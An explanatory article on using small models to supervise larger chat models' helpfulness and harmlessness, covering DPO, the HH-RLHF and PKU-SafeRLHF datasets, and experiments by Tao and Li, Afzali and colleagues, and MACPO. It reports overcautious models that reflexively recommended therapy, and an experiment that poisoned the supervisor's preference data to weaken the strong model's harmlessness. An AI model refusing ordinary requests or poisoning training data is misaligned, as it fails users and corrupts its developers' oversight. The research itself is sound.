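# Small Models as Supervisors of the Helpfulness and Harmlessness of Larger Chat Models

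## How a small model can supervise a larger chat model

A chat model is a large language model that developers have trained further to answer people's requests in conversation. Much of this training aims at helpfulness, which is how well an answer serves the user's request, and harmlessness, which is how well it avoids dangerous, abusive or otherwise harmful content. Developers usually teach both by having people judge the model's answers and training the model towards the answers they prefer.

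A small language model can take over part of this work. Developers first teach it human preferences, then use its choices, its own answers or its corrections to steer a model many times its size. The small model is called the weak supervisor and the larger one the strong model. "Small" is relative. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) counts BERT, with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as small beside the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-8B, and LLaMA-8B as small beside GPT-4. Most experiments on chat models used systems released between 2019 and 2024, so their scores don't describe the systems of 2026.

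### Where the setup comes from

One motive for using a small model as a supervisor is cost. Human labels take a lot of labour and labels from the largest commercial models are expensive, so *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) proposes small models as a middle ground. The other motive is that training on human judgment works as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may not always be able to. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that produces a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run.

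Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the superhuman system. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task and recorded its predictions on held-out examples. They then trained a much larger model on those predictions, mistakes included. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on the correct labels, and used its score as the ceiling for how well the larger model could do the task with error-free supervision.

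Three scores come out of this, and a single ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR), combines them:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weakly supervised strong model} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels scores 70. It has closed 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 50%. PGR would be 0% if the strong model only matched its supervisor and 100% if it reached the ceiling. PGR doesn't show the size of the gap, and it is more sensitive to noise when the gap is small. If the supervisor scored 78, one point of noise in the strong model's score would move PGR by 50 percentage points, compared with 5 when the supervisor scores 60.

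Burns and colleagues argue that PGR can be above zero, even when the labels are flawed, because pretraining has already given the strong model a good internal representation of many tasks. The labels then only have to draw out an ability, not teach it. On 22 language-classification benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap.

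Strong models can also copy their supervisors' errors. In the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) found that strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and that they began to overfit the supervisors' errors before finishing one pass through the data. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives error bounds consistent with these findings. The bounds depend on the weak model's accuracy and calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right), and they suggest that the strong model should not be trained for too long on weak labels.

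Burns and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the analogy, both of which would make present results look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, so they may easily imitate a human supervisor's mistakes, whereas nobody has pretrained today's strong models to imitate small models. Today's pretraining data also already contains human-level work on most of the tasks in question, while a superhuman ability might have no such examples and could be harder to draw out.

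### How chat differs from a task with an answer key

Every item in those 22 benchmarks has one correct label out of two. The same experiments also used chess puzzles, where the model must find the single best first move. In chat, however, a request for advice on a difficult letter has many good answers, which may have hardly a sentence in common, and the only available standard for comparing them is which one people tend to prefer.

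The third task in OpenAI's study was the closest to chat. Models predicted which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, and the strong models recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of these predictions and did not use them to train a chat model, so they left open whether a weakly supervised chat model would behave better.

The other complication is that the two goals of chat, helpfulness and harmlessness, can conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) mentions a request for a plan to rob a bank as typical of what testers at the AI company Anthropic tried. A workable plan would fully meet the request but be very harmful, while a flat refusal would avoid the harm but not help the user. Most people would accept the refusal here, so this conflict is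 easy to settle.

Suppose a user writes that they are fed up with their boss and asks how to get through the week. Practical advice would help them and harm nobody, but a model that has learned to be too cautious may still treat the message as sensitive. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to harmlessness being easier to score well on than helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a harmful prompt, and to produce it the model only has to recognise that the prompt is harmful, which is much less than being helpful requires.

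They also found that scoring models trained only on helpfulness judgments did far worse than chance on harmlessness judgments, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed this, but less well in small models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This is a problem for weak supervision, which uses a small judge by design.

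### From preference pairs to a trained model

Without an answer key, the basic unit of data is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. To learn from pairs, researchers usually assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

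$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes none of these chances, so the scores rank answers but don't set a threshold for an acceptable one.

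The simplest way to train a chat model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and the loss falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. SFT needs good answers and doesn't use bad ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, developers begin with an SFT model, gather preference pairs from its answers, and fit a reward model, a network that outputs the score $r$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on each pair is

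$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is close to zero when the preferred answer leads by a wide margin and grows when the order is wrong. The chat model then generates answers, receives the reward model's score for each, and adjusts its weights to score higher. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from their starting point, holds it back. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it has seen. Without it the chat model could wander off to answers that score well and read badly, or settle on a single high-scoring reply.

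Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The penalised objective of RLHF has an exact best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turn this equation around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

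$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here $\pi$ is the chat model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels, and the pair loss becomes a loss on the chat model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

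DPO training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, each relative to the starting model, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Any model trained this way, including a small chat model, can then judge answers it did not write without further training. Developers score an answer by the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

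### The two main datasets

People have to label the first pairs of replies. For the HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) dataset, Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers on the task platform MTurk and others on the freelance site Upwork. About 20 especially productive workers had produced some 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep. The workers chatted with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. Three rounds of collection gave about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), models trained on both kinds are significantly more harmless than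 models trained on helpfulness alone.

The workers who labelled HH-RLHF had no detailed definition of helpfulness or harmlessness, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. A "true label" in this data is therefore one person's choice, and a small model that predicts a different one is not necessarily wrong. Also, because workers steered the harmlessness conversations towards the worse reply, the data contains many examples of what to avoid but few good answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted their models to explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it, but they say their collection method made this hard to learn.

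*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University, separates the two goals more thoroughly. Language models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts, most of which were meant to invite a harmful reply. The answers came from Alpaca models, which are Llama base models after SFT on a public set of 52,000 instructions. The team chose models of 7 or 8 billion parameters so that academic groups would have the resources to work with them. Twenty-eight paid annotators, working jointly with AI labelling, marked 265,000 question-answer pairs for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

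The dataset also has 166,800 preference comparisons. Some carry two labels, one for the more helpful answer and one for the less harmful, so a different answer can win on each. Others carry one overall choice, in which the annotator has already traded helpfulness against harmlessness. Ji and colleagues use the safe-or-unsafe marks on single answers to train a "cost model" whose zero point is the boundary between safe and unsafe. A plain Bradley-Terry score has no such boundary, because comparisons alone cannot provide one.

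They then trained Alpaca models on each kind of label. For the Llama 2 version, training on single-choice data gave a win rate over the untrained model of 84.3% on helpfulness and 88.6% on harmlessness. Training on two-label data raised these to 87.4% and 94.0%. Part of the gain may come from the algorithm, because the two-label runs also used a different one that treats safety as a constraint.

### Three channels of supervision

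A small model can supervise a larger one by choosing between its answers, by supplying answers or a reward signal, or by rewriting its output.

| Channel | What goes into the small model | What comes out | Do the strong model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between answers | A prompt and two answers | A label for the better answer | Yes, through DPO or RLHF on the labels |
| Supplying answers | A prompt | An answer for the strong model to reproduce | Yes, through SFT |
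| Supplying a reward signal | A prompt and a whole or partial answer | A score | Yes if the score drives training, no if it only guides generation |
| Rewriting answers | A prompt and the strong model's answer | An improved answer | No, unless developers later train on the rewritten answers |

Tao and Li supervise a larger model by having a small model choose between existing answers. They split the HH-RLHF training pairs into two parts and train the small model by DPO on the first part, using the human labels. In the second part, they discard the human labels, compute the small model's log-ratio score for both answers in each pair, and label the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then train the larger model by DPO on these labels. Because the small model doesn't write the answers, the larger model can learn from answers better than any the small model could have produced.

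Having the small model supply answers loses that advantage, because the training targets are only as good as the small model's own writing. Using it to provide a reward signal recovers some of the advantage, and can work without training the large model. In Weak-to-Strong Search, as Chen and Varoquaux summarise it, two small models, one tuned on preferences and one untuned, each assign a probability to the text that the large model is producing. The search favours continuations to which the tuned model gives a higher probability relative to the untuned model.

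Rewriting also leaves the strong model unchanged. A corrector, of which Aligner is the main example, takes the finished answer and returns a better one, so it works even on a commercial model whose weights are unavailable. However, it requires running an extra model on every request. Because the user reads the corrector's text, better answers don't show that the strong model has learned anything, and transfer to the strong model can't be measured with PGR until someone trains it on the corrected answers.

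## Small models that choose between two answers

Tao and Li ran the main test of this channel, using a weak supervisor of 125 million parameters to train strong models ten to a hundred times its size. Strong models trained on the small model's choices scored as well as those trained on human choices, and usually slightly better. A 2026 follow-up with newer models had similar results. These results are hard to interpret because the human choices in HH-RLHF are so noisy that a supervisor may not need to be very good to match them.

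### Training on a small model's labels

The supervisor was OPT-125M, the smallest of a family of open models. Tao and Li dropped HH-RLHF conversations longer than 512 tokens (word pieces), which left 100,000 training pairs. They split these in half for the main experiment.

They trained OPT-125M on the first half in two stages, SFT on the answers people had preferred and then DPO on the human labels. Its score for an answer in the second half is the log-ratio from DPO, known as the implicit reward, with the SFT version as the starting model:

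$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose DPO has made answer A three times as probable as before and answer B half as probable. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that they used, A scores 0.11 and B scores −0.07, so A is preferred. The choice doesn't depend on which answer is more probable outright, which is useful because a long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one. $\beta$ multiplies both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice either.

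The researchers then trained each strong model in the same two stages on the second half of the pairs, using the small model's choices instead of the human ones. They trained another copy of each strong model on the same pairs with the original human labels, so the two copies differ only in the source of their labels.

### How the strong models scored

The main measure is gold reward, the average score that a separate reward model built on Mistral-7B gives to the strong model's answers on test prompts. It is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment.

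| Strong model | Gold reward with OPT-125M's labels | Gold reward with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

OPT-1.3B scores about 2.2 before any of this training. Both sets of labels improve its score by roughly 2.5 points, and the two resulting scores differ by 0.21. If gold reward behaves like a Bradley-Terry score, a lead of 0.21 gives an answer about a 55% chance of being preferred.

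The difference is also small compared with the variation between runs. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data and got averages of 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard deviations are therefore about 0.36, more than twice the gap between the averages. The small model's labels did come out ahead for all seven strong models, and for all four OPT models on a second dataset of Reddit summaries, which is some evidence that they are better. But the seven results in the table all use labels from one supervisor, so they aren't seven independent tests. When GPT-Neo-125M replaced OPT-125M as the supervisor, OPT-1.3B scored 4.55, slightly below the human-label figure. It seems fair to conclude that the small model's labels are as good as human labels, but not yet that they are better.

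For five of the strong models, GPT-4 also compared the two copies on 100 test prompts, and the win rate was close to 50% each time. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is about ten points either way, so this test could easily miss a modest advantage for one copy. GPT-4 was told to give a single overall score covering harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and gold reward is also a single number. If one copy were more helpful but less harmless than the other, the two could still score about the same on both measures.

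Tao and Li then kept OPT-1.3B as the strong model and changed the supervisor. Gold reward was 4.84 with OPT-125M, 4.78 with another OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with Llama-3-8B and 4.52 with GPT-4. They conclude that the supervisor's size matters little, which seems right for the three supervisors they trained on human labels. GPT-4 was only prompted, so its score may be lower just because it wasn't trained on the HH-RLHF workers' preferences.

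The amount of labelled data mattered somewhat more:

| Share of pairs with human labels for the supervisor | Gold reward with OPT-125M's labels | Gold reward with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 1/8 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/4 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

Even when the small model trained on only one sixteenth of the data, about 6,250 labels, its labels were nearly as good as the human ones. The strong model trained on the remaining pairs, so in the top row of the human column it had human labels for fifteen sixteenths of the data, yet it scored lower than it did with half. This is another sign that differences of two or three tenths in this experiment could be due to chance.

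### Good supervision or noisy human labels?

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, yet a model trained on them was, surprisingly, as good as one trained on the human labels. Tao and Li found that when the labels differed, OPT-125M's choice had the higher gold reward in 44.3% of pairs, and GPT-4 preferred OPT-125M's choice in 46%. They take this as evidence that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgment.

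The human choice therefore scored at least as high in the other 55.7% of disagreements. Since disagreements make up 39.4% of all pairs, the gold reward model scores the small model's choice higher on about 17.5% of all pairs, and the human choice at least as high on about 22%. By this measure, the human labels are better overall. The chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one is also larger for the human labels, at 1.52 compared with 1.23 for the small model's.

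Noisy human labels would also produce a share near one half with a decent but unremarkable supervisor. If people pick the better answer in 75% of pairs, the small model picks it in 71%, and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on about 60% of pairs, and the small model would be right in about 45% of the disagreements. Even a supervisor that chose at random would be right in 44% of its disagreements with people who were right only 56% of the time. The 44.3% figure is therefore good evidence about the human labels but, taken alone, very weak evidence about the supervisor.

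A control experiment gives better evidence that the supervision is good. Tao and Li flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random, so that they matched the original labels 60.6% of the time, as the small model's labels did. OPT-1.3B scored 3.91 when trained on these labels and 4.84 when trained on the small model's. They also trained it only on the pairs where the small model disagreed with the human label, using the small model's choice, and it scored 4.01. When they trained it on the same number of randomly chosen pairs with the human labels reversed, it scored 1.53, below the untrained model. These gaps are much too big to be noise between runs.

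The small model's disagreements with the human labels are far less harmful than random errors, seemingly because they fall on pairs whose answers are close in quality. The small model's choice led the other answer by 2.27 points of gold reward on pairs where it agreed with the human, and trailed by only 0.36 where it disagreed. GPT-4 also had trouble with the disputed pairs. When Tao and Li asked it the same question ten times, its majority answer took 84% of the votes on agreed pairs but only 66% on disputed ones, close to the 62% that random guessing would give on average.

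The small model mostly gets the clear cases right, and in the close ones it hardly matters which answer it labels as better. Human annotators also have difficulty with close cases. Yeh, Wang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, examined part of HH-RLHF by hand in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024). Some labels were plain mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the preferred reply offered more board games. More often, the annotators judged by different criteria, or agreed on what was wrong with a reply but disagreed on how much it mattered. In other cases both replies were harmful, or both were irrelevant. Annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to prefer one reply even when both gave workable ways of cheating in an exam.

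Outright contradictions between annotators become rare when they can declare a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment in which trained experts and members of the public compared 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, only one group declared a tie. The prompts covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the figures may differ for harmlessness.

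A model trained on noisy labels could also be more reliable than any one of those labels. A worker's slip on one pair is unrelated to slips on other pairs, so a model that fits tens of thousands of labels tends to learn what they have in common. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found signs of this in HH-RLHF. They searched for labels that clashed with the labels on similar prompts and had Gemini 3.1 Pro decide which were errors. A model they trained by DPO on data that included these errors ranked only 41% of the erroneous pairs in the order of their labels, compared with 71% of the clean pairs, so it had mostly not learned the bad labels despite training on them. Repairing or removing the flagged labels raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6% overall. This evidence is weaker because a language model decided what counted as an error, and language models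 may share preferences that people don't.

Averaging removes only random errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned systematically one way. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A small model trained on labels that share a bias would learn it and pass it on.

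Noise also affects the interpretation of the earlier result by Burns and colleagues, whose strong models recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting human preferences. Tao and Li argue that accuracy on a noisy test set is a questionable measure and that models should be judged by the quality of their generated answers. This objection is reasonable, but the gold reward model used to judge that quality is also imperfect, since it too was trained on preference data.

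### Giving confident choices more weight

If the close pairs carry little information, a natural improvement is to give them less weight. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) does this with confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO).

Afzali and colleagues first change how the small model learns to judge. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score $s_w(x,y)$, and train the whole model on the human-labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, as for a reward model in RLHF, instead of using DPO's implicit reward. OPT-125M trained this way matched 63.8% of held-out human labels on HH-RLHF. When they trained OPT-125M with Tao and Li's recipe instead, it matched only 52.1%, and training took about twice as long.

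The small model then labels the remaining pairs. With $y^+$ for the answer it prefers and $y^-$ for the other, the margin between the two scores sets a weight for each pair:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w(x,y^+) - s_w(x,y^-)) - 0.5\big)$$

A margin of 0.2 gives $\sigma \approx 0.55$ and a weight of about 0.10. A margin of 2 gives $\sigma \approx 0.88$ and a weight of about 0.76, so the second pair counts more than seven times as much as the first. If the small model's probabilities are accurate, the weight is the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong, or 0.88 − 0.12 in the second case.

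They then multiply the strong model's DPO loss on each pair by this weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}} = C \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

A pair on which the small model has no preference gets a weight of zero and drops out of training. This roughly substitutes for the missing "both are bad" option. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal money from someone's bank account, and both replies go along with the request. The small model gives that pair a weight of 0.06. But the weighting isn't always this sensible. When a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, the small model prefers "You can download it from your browser" to a reply with a link, and the pair gets a weight of 0.9999.

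Afzali and colleagues trained the small model on 30% of the human labels and the strong model on the other 70% of pairs. They report gold reward accuracy, which is how often the gold reward model scores the trained model's answer above that of the same model after only SFT. Besides DPO, they tried the variants IPO, which adds protection against overfitting, and rDPO, which corrects for an assumed share of flipped labels. The averages below cover HH-RLHF, the Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

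| Strong model and loss | HH-RLHF: human / small model / weighted (%) | Average of three datasets: human / small model / weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 56.9 / 56.7 / 61.3 | 58.4 / 57.9 / 60.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.2 / 62.8 / 63.5 | 58.3 / 57.9 / 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, rDPO | 55.9 / 57.6 / 63.0 | 56.3 / 55.5 / 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 78.8 / 81.4 / 80.6 | 73.7 / 74.8 / 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 83.4 / 81.0 / 86.8 | 74.6 / 73.7 / 77.2 |
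| Qwen2.5-14B, rDPO | 81.2 / 82.2 / 86.2 | 73.5 / 74.6 / 77.3 |

The weighted labels beat the human labels in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, loss and dataset, and beat the unweighted labels in 16. The paper's average gains of 5% and 5.2% are relative, equivalent to about 3.3 and 3.4 percentage points. The "human" labels for UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, so only the other two datasets compare the small model with people.

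Each figure also comes from a single training run, which Afzali and colleagues attribute to the cost of the experiments. They calculated standard deviations by dividing the test prompts into three groups, so these don't show how much retraining the model would change a result. For OPT-13B with DPO on HH-RLHF, the deviations are 4.4 points for human labels and 3.0 for weighted labels, about as large as the gap between the two scores. The pattern across all 18 combinations is more convincing than any single result. The paper's headline claim, that CW-PO with 20% of the human labels beats DPO with all of them, rests on a difference of 0.6 points (70.3% versus 69.7%).

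The unweighted labels also did oddly well. In the first row of the table, a small model agreed with people barely more often than chance, yet its labels gave almost the same score as human labels. Perhaps the disagreements again fell on pairs that hardly matter, though nearly half of all pairs would then have to be like that. Or perhaps this score isn't very sensitive to the labels. The SFT starting points also differ, because each strong model first learned from the answers its own annotator chose. If each trained model is compared with its own starting point, a worse start makes a high score easier to reach.

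### Keeping only the most confident 30%

Afzali and colleagues got the idea for the weights from a simpler experiment, in which they trained the strong model on only the 30% of pairs with the largest margins.

| Strong model and data | Top 30% of the small model's labels (%) | All of the small model's labels (%) | Human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmless | 72.3 | 67.4 | 66.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, helpful | 70.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
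| OPT-1.3B, both | 67.7 | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | 70.6 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpful | 58.7 | 52.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 71.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

Training on fewer pairs gave better results in every row, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison with human labels is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper the same two strong models score 71.5% and 71.1% with human labels on the combined data, not 64.4% and 61.8%. Compared with those higher figures, training on the top 30% would give a clearly lower score for OPT-1.3B and about the same score for Qwen2.5-7B.

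The experiment also changes both who labels the pairs and which pairs the strong model sees. Separating the two effects would require human labels on the same confident 30%. Tao and Li ran something close to this. They trained OPT-1.3B on the 60.6% of pairs where the small model and the human agreed, and it scored 4.78. With human labels on a random 60.6% of pairs, it scored 4.57. The difference is small enough to be chance, but because every label in both sets was the human one, it suggests that part of what the small model contributes is picking out clearer pairs, and that human labels might gain from the same weighting.

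### How accurate the small annotators are

Afzali and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with the Bradley-Terry loss and found that the larger models' choices matched human labels only slightly more often than the smaller models' choices did.

| Annotator | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Reddit summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.5 | 63.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.9 | 64.7 | 61.0 |
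| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 65.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.9 |

A model 14 times as large scores about four points higher on each of the two chat goals. Afzali and colleagues suggest that choosing the better of two answers is a simple enough task for a small model. Noise in the labels could also explain why the gain is small. Even the smallest annotator predicts the HH-RLHF workers' choices about as well as Anthropic's own researchers did. When many labels are close to arbitrary, no annotator can score very high, and the scores will hide much of the difference between a shallow judge and a careful one. The table is therefore weak evidence that small models judge difficult cases as well as large ones.

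OPT-125M's accuracy on harmlessness rose from 62.6% with a tenth of the training data to 67.2% with three tenths, then levelled off. On helpfulness it rose from 61.9% to 65.3% over the same range. When one OPT-125M judged both goals, it reached only 61.9% with three tenths of the data, which fits the finding by Bai and colleagues that small models perform less well on a mixture of the two.

The strong model takes on its supervisor's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then had it label an evenly balanced set of pairs for the strong model, Qwen2.5-7B. With 80% harmlessness labels and the weighted loss, the strong model gained 1.1 points on harmlessness and lost 3.1 on helpfulness, compared with an even mixture. With 80% helpfulness labels, it gained 3.5 on helpfulness and lost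 4.4 on harmlessness. Errors that the labels share also reach the strong model. When the researchers poisoned the supervisor's training data with harmful answers marked as preferred, raising the poisoned share from 5% to 20% cut the strong model's harmlessness score from 69.3% to 65.1% with the weighted loss, and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it.

### Where the labels and the answers come from

In all of these experiments, the small model first learns from human labels. This reduces the number of human judgments needed to a few thousand, which addresses the concern about cost. The other reason for studying weak supervision was that people may one day be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. A small model trained on their labels would then learn from the same unreliable judgments. HH-RLHF doesn't test that situation, because people could read and compare every reply.

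The answers in each HH-RLHF pair also existed before the experiment began. Most came from Anthropic models of about 52 billion parameters, at least four times the size of any OPT model that Tao and Li trained. The "strong" models were therefore learning from a larger model's text as well as from a small model's choices. Learning from that text helped considerably. When Tao and Li removed the SFT stage, in which the strong model learns to copy the preferred answers, OPT-1.3B's gold reward fell from 4.84 to 3.83 with the small model's labels and from 4.63 to 3.77 with human labels. A developer training the best available model would have no better model's answers to copy.

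Such a developer would have the strong model write its own answers and ask the small model to choose between them. Afzali and colleagues tried this in an appendix, with Qwen2.5-0.5B supervising Qwen2.5-3B. At each step, the strong model wrote two new answers, the small model picked one, and a DPO update followed. On HH-RLHF, gold reward accuracy was 55.1% with weighted labels and 56.3% with unweighted labels, compared with 73.3% when the same strong model was trained with weighted labels on ready-made pairs. On the Reddit summaries, accuracy was 46.2% with weighted labels and 44.1% with unweighted labels, which means that the trained model's summaries usually scored lower than those it wrote before this stage.

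The supervisor's size doesn't seem to be the cause, because the strong model reached 85.3% on HH-RLHF and 66.9% on the summaries with an off-the-shelf reward model that also had about 0.5 billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues attribute the problem to the annotator's training data, which contained only older, ready-made answers. The strong model's new answers differed from these and kept changing during training. The researchers suggest updating the annotator continually, but they haven't tested this.

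## Small models that supply answers or a reward signal

When a small model writes the answers for SFT, the strong model picks up its tone, habits and factual errors along with anything good in the answers. A small model that labels existing pairs, as in the experiments by Tao and Li and by Afzali and colleagues, contributes no text of its own.

Training on a smaller model's answers can greatly lower a larger model's scores. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two sets of general requests on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Averaged over the two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 35.2 before any further training and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 22.8. After SFT on the 3B model's answers, the 7B model scored 23.4, losing almost all of its lead. When preference training first raised the 3B model's score to 37.8,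 a 7B model trained on its improved answers scored 35.9. Each 7B model scored close to the model whose answers it learned from. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse, falling from 26.5 to 14.1, although the 3B model that supplied its training answers scored 21.8.

Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to improve the answers over several rounds, with the strong model helping to train its own supervisors. The other is to measure how preference training changed the small model's probabilities and pass that change on to the strong model.

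### How MACPO exchanges answers

In *MACPO* (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization), Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used three small teachers, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to supervise a larger student, Llama-2-70B. All four were base models with no chat training. They ran the procedure separately on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, and PKU-SafeRLHF, where they kept only examples whose preferred answer was safe. They took 10,000 training examples from each of the three and split them in half.

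The teachers first train with SFT on the preferred answers in the first half. One teacher then answers the questions in the second half, and the student trains with SFT on those answers. MACPO starts from this student and is also compared with it as a baseline.

Lyu and colleagues also make a "negative" copy of each model. The negative teachers learn from examples of bad behaviour in the first half, and the negative student learns from a negative teacher's answers. These copies stay fixed from then on, and their only job is to write bad answers. Each round then has four steps:

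1. Every teacher answers each question in the second half, and the student's probabilities determine which of the three answers becomes the preferred one.
2. The negative student writes the rejected answer.
3. The student trains on these pairs by DPO.
4. The updated student answers the same questions. Each teacher trains by DPO with the student's answer as the preferred one and an answer from its own negative copy as the rejected one.

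Each model therefore learns what to do from other models and what to avoid from a negative copy of itself. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them mostly reinforces its existing habits. The model might itself write the bad answers that its negative copy gives, so making them less likely should change its behaviour more than penalising answers it would never have given.

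To pick among the three teachers' answers, Lyu and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how surprising the student finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{ppl}(y) = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P_S(y_m \mid x, y_{<m})}\right)^{1/n}$$

If the student gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. The answer with the lowest perplexity becomes the preferred one, on the theory that a very surprising answer probably contains mistakes.

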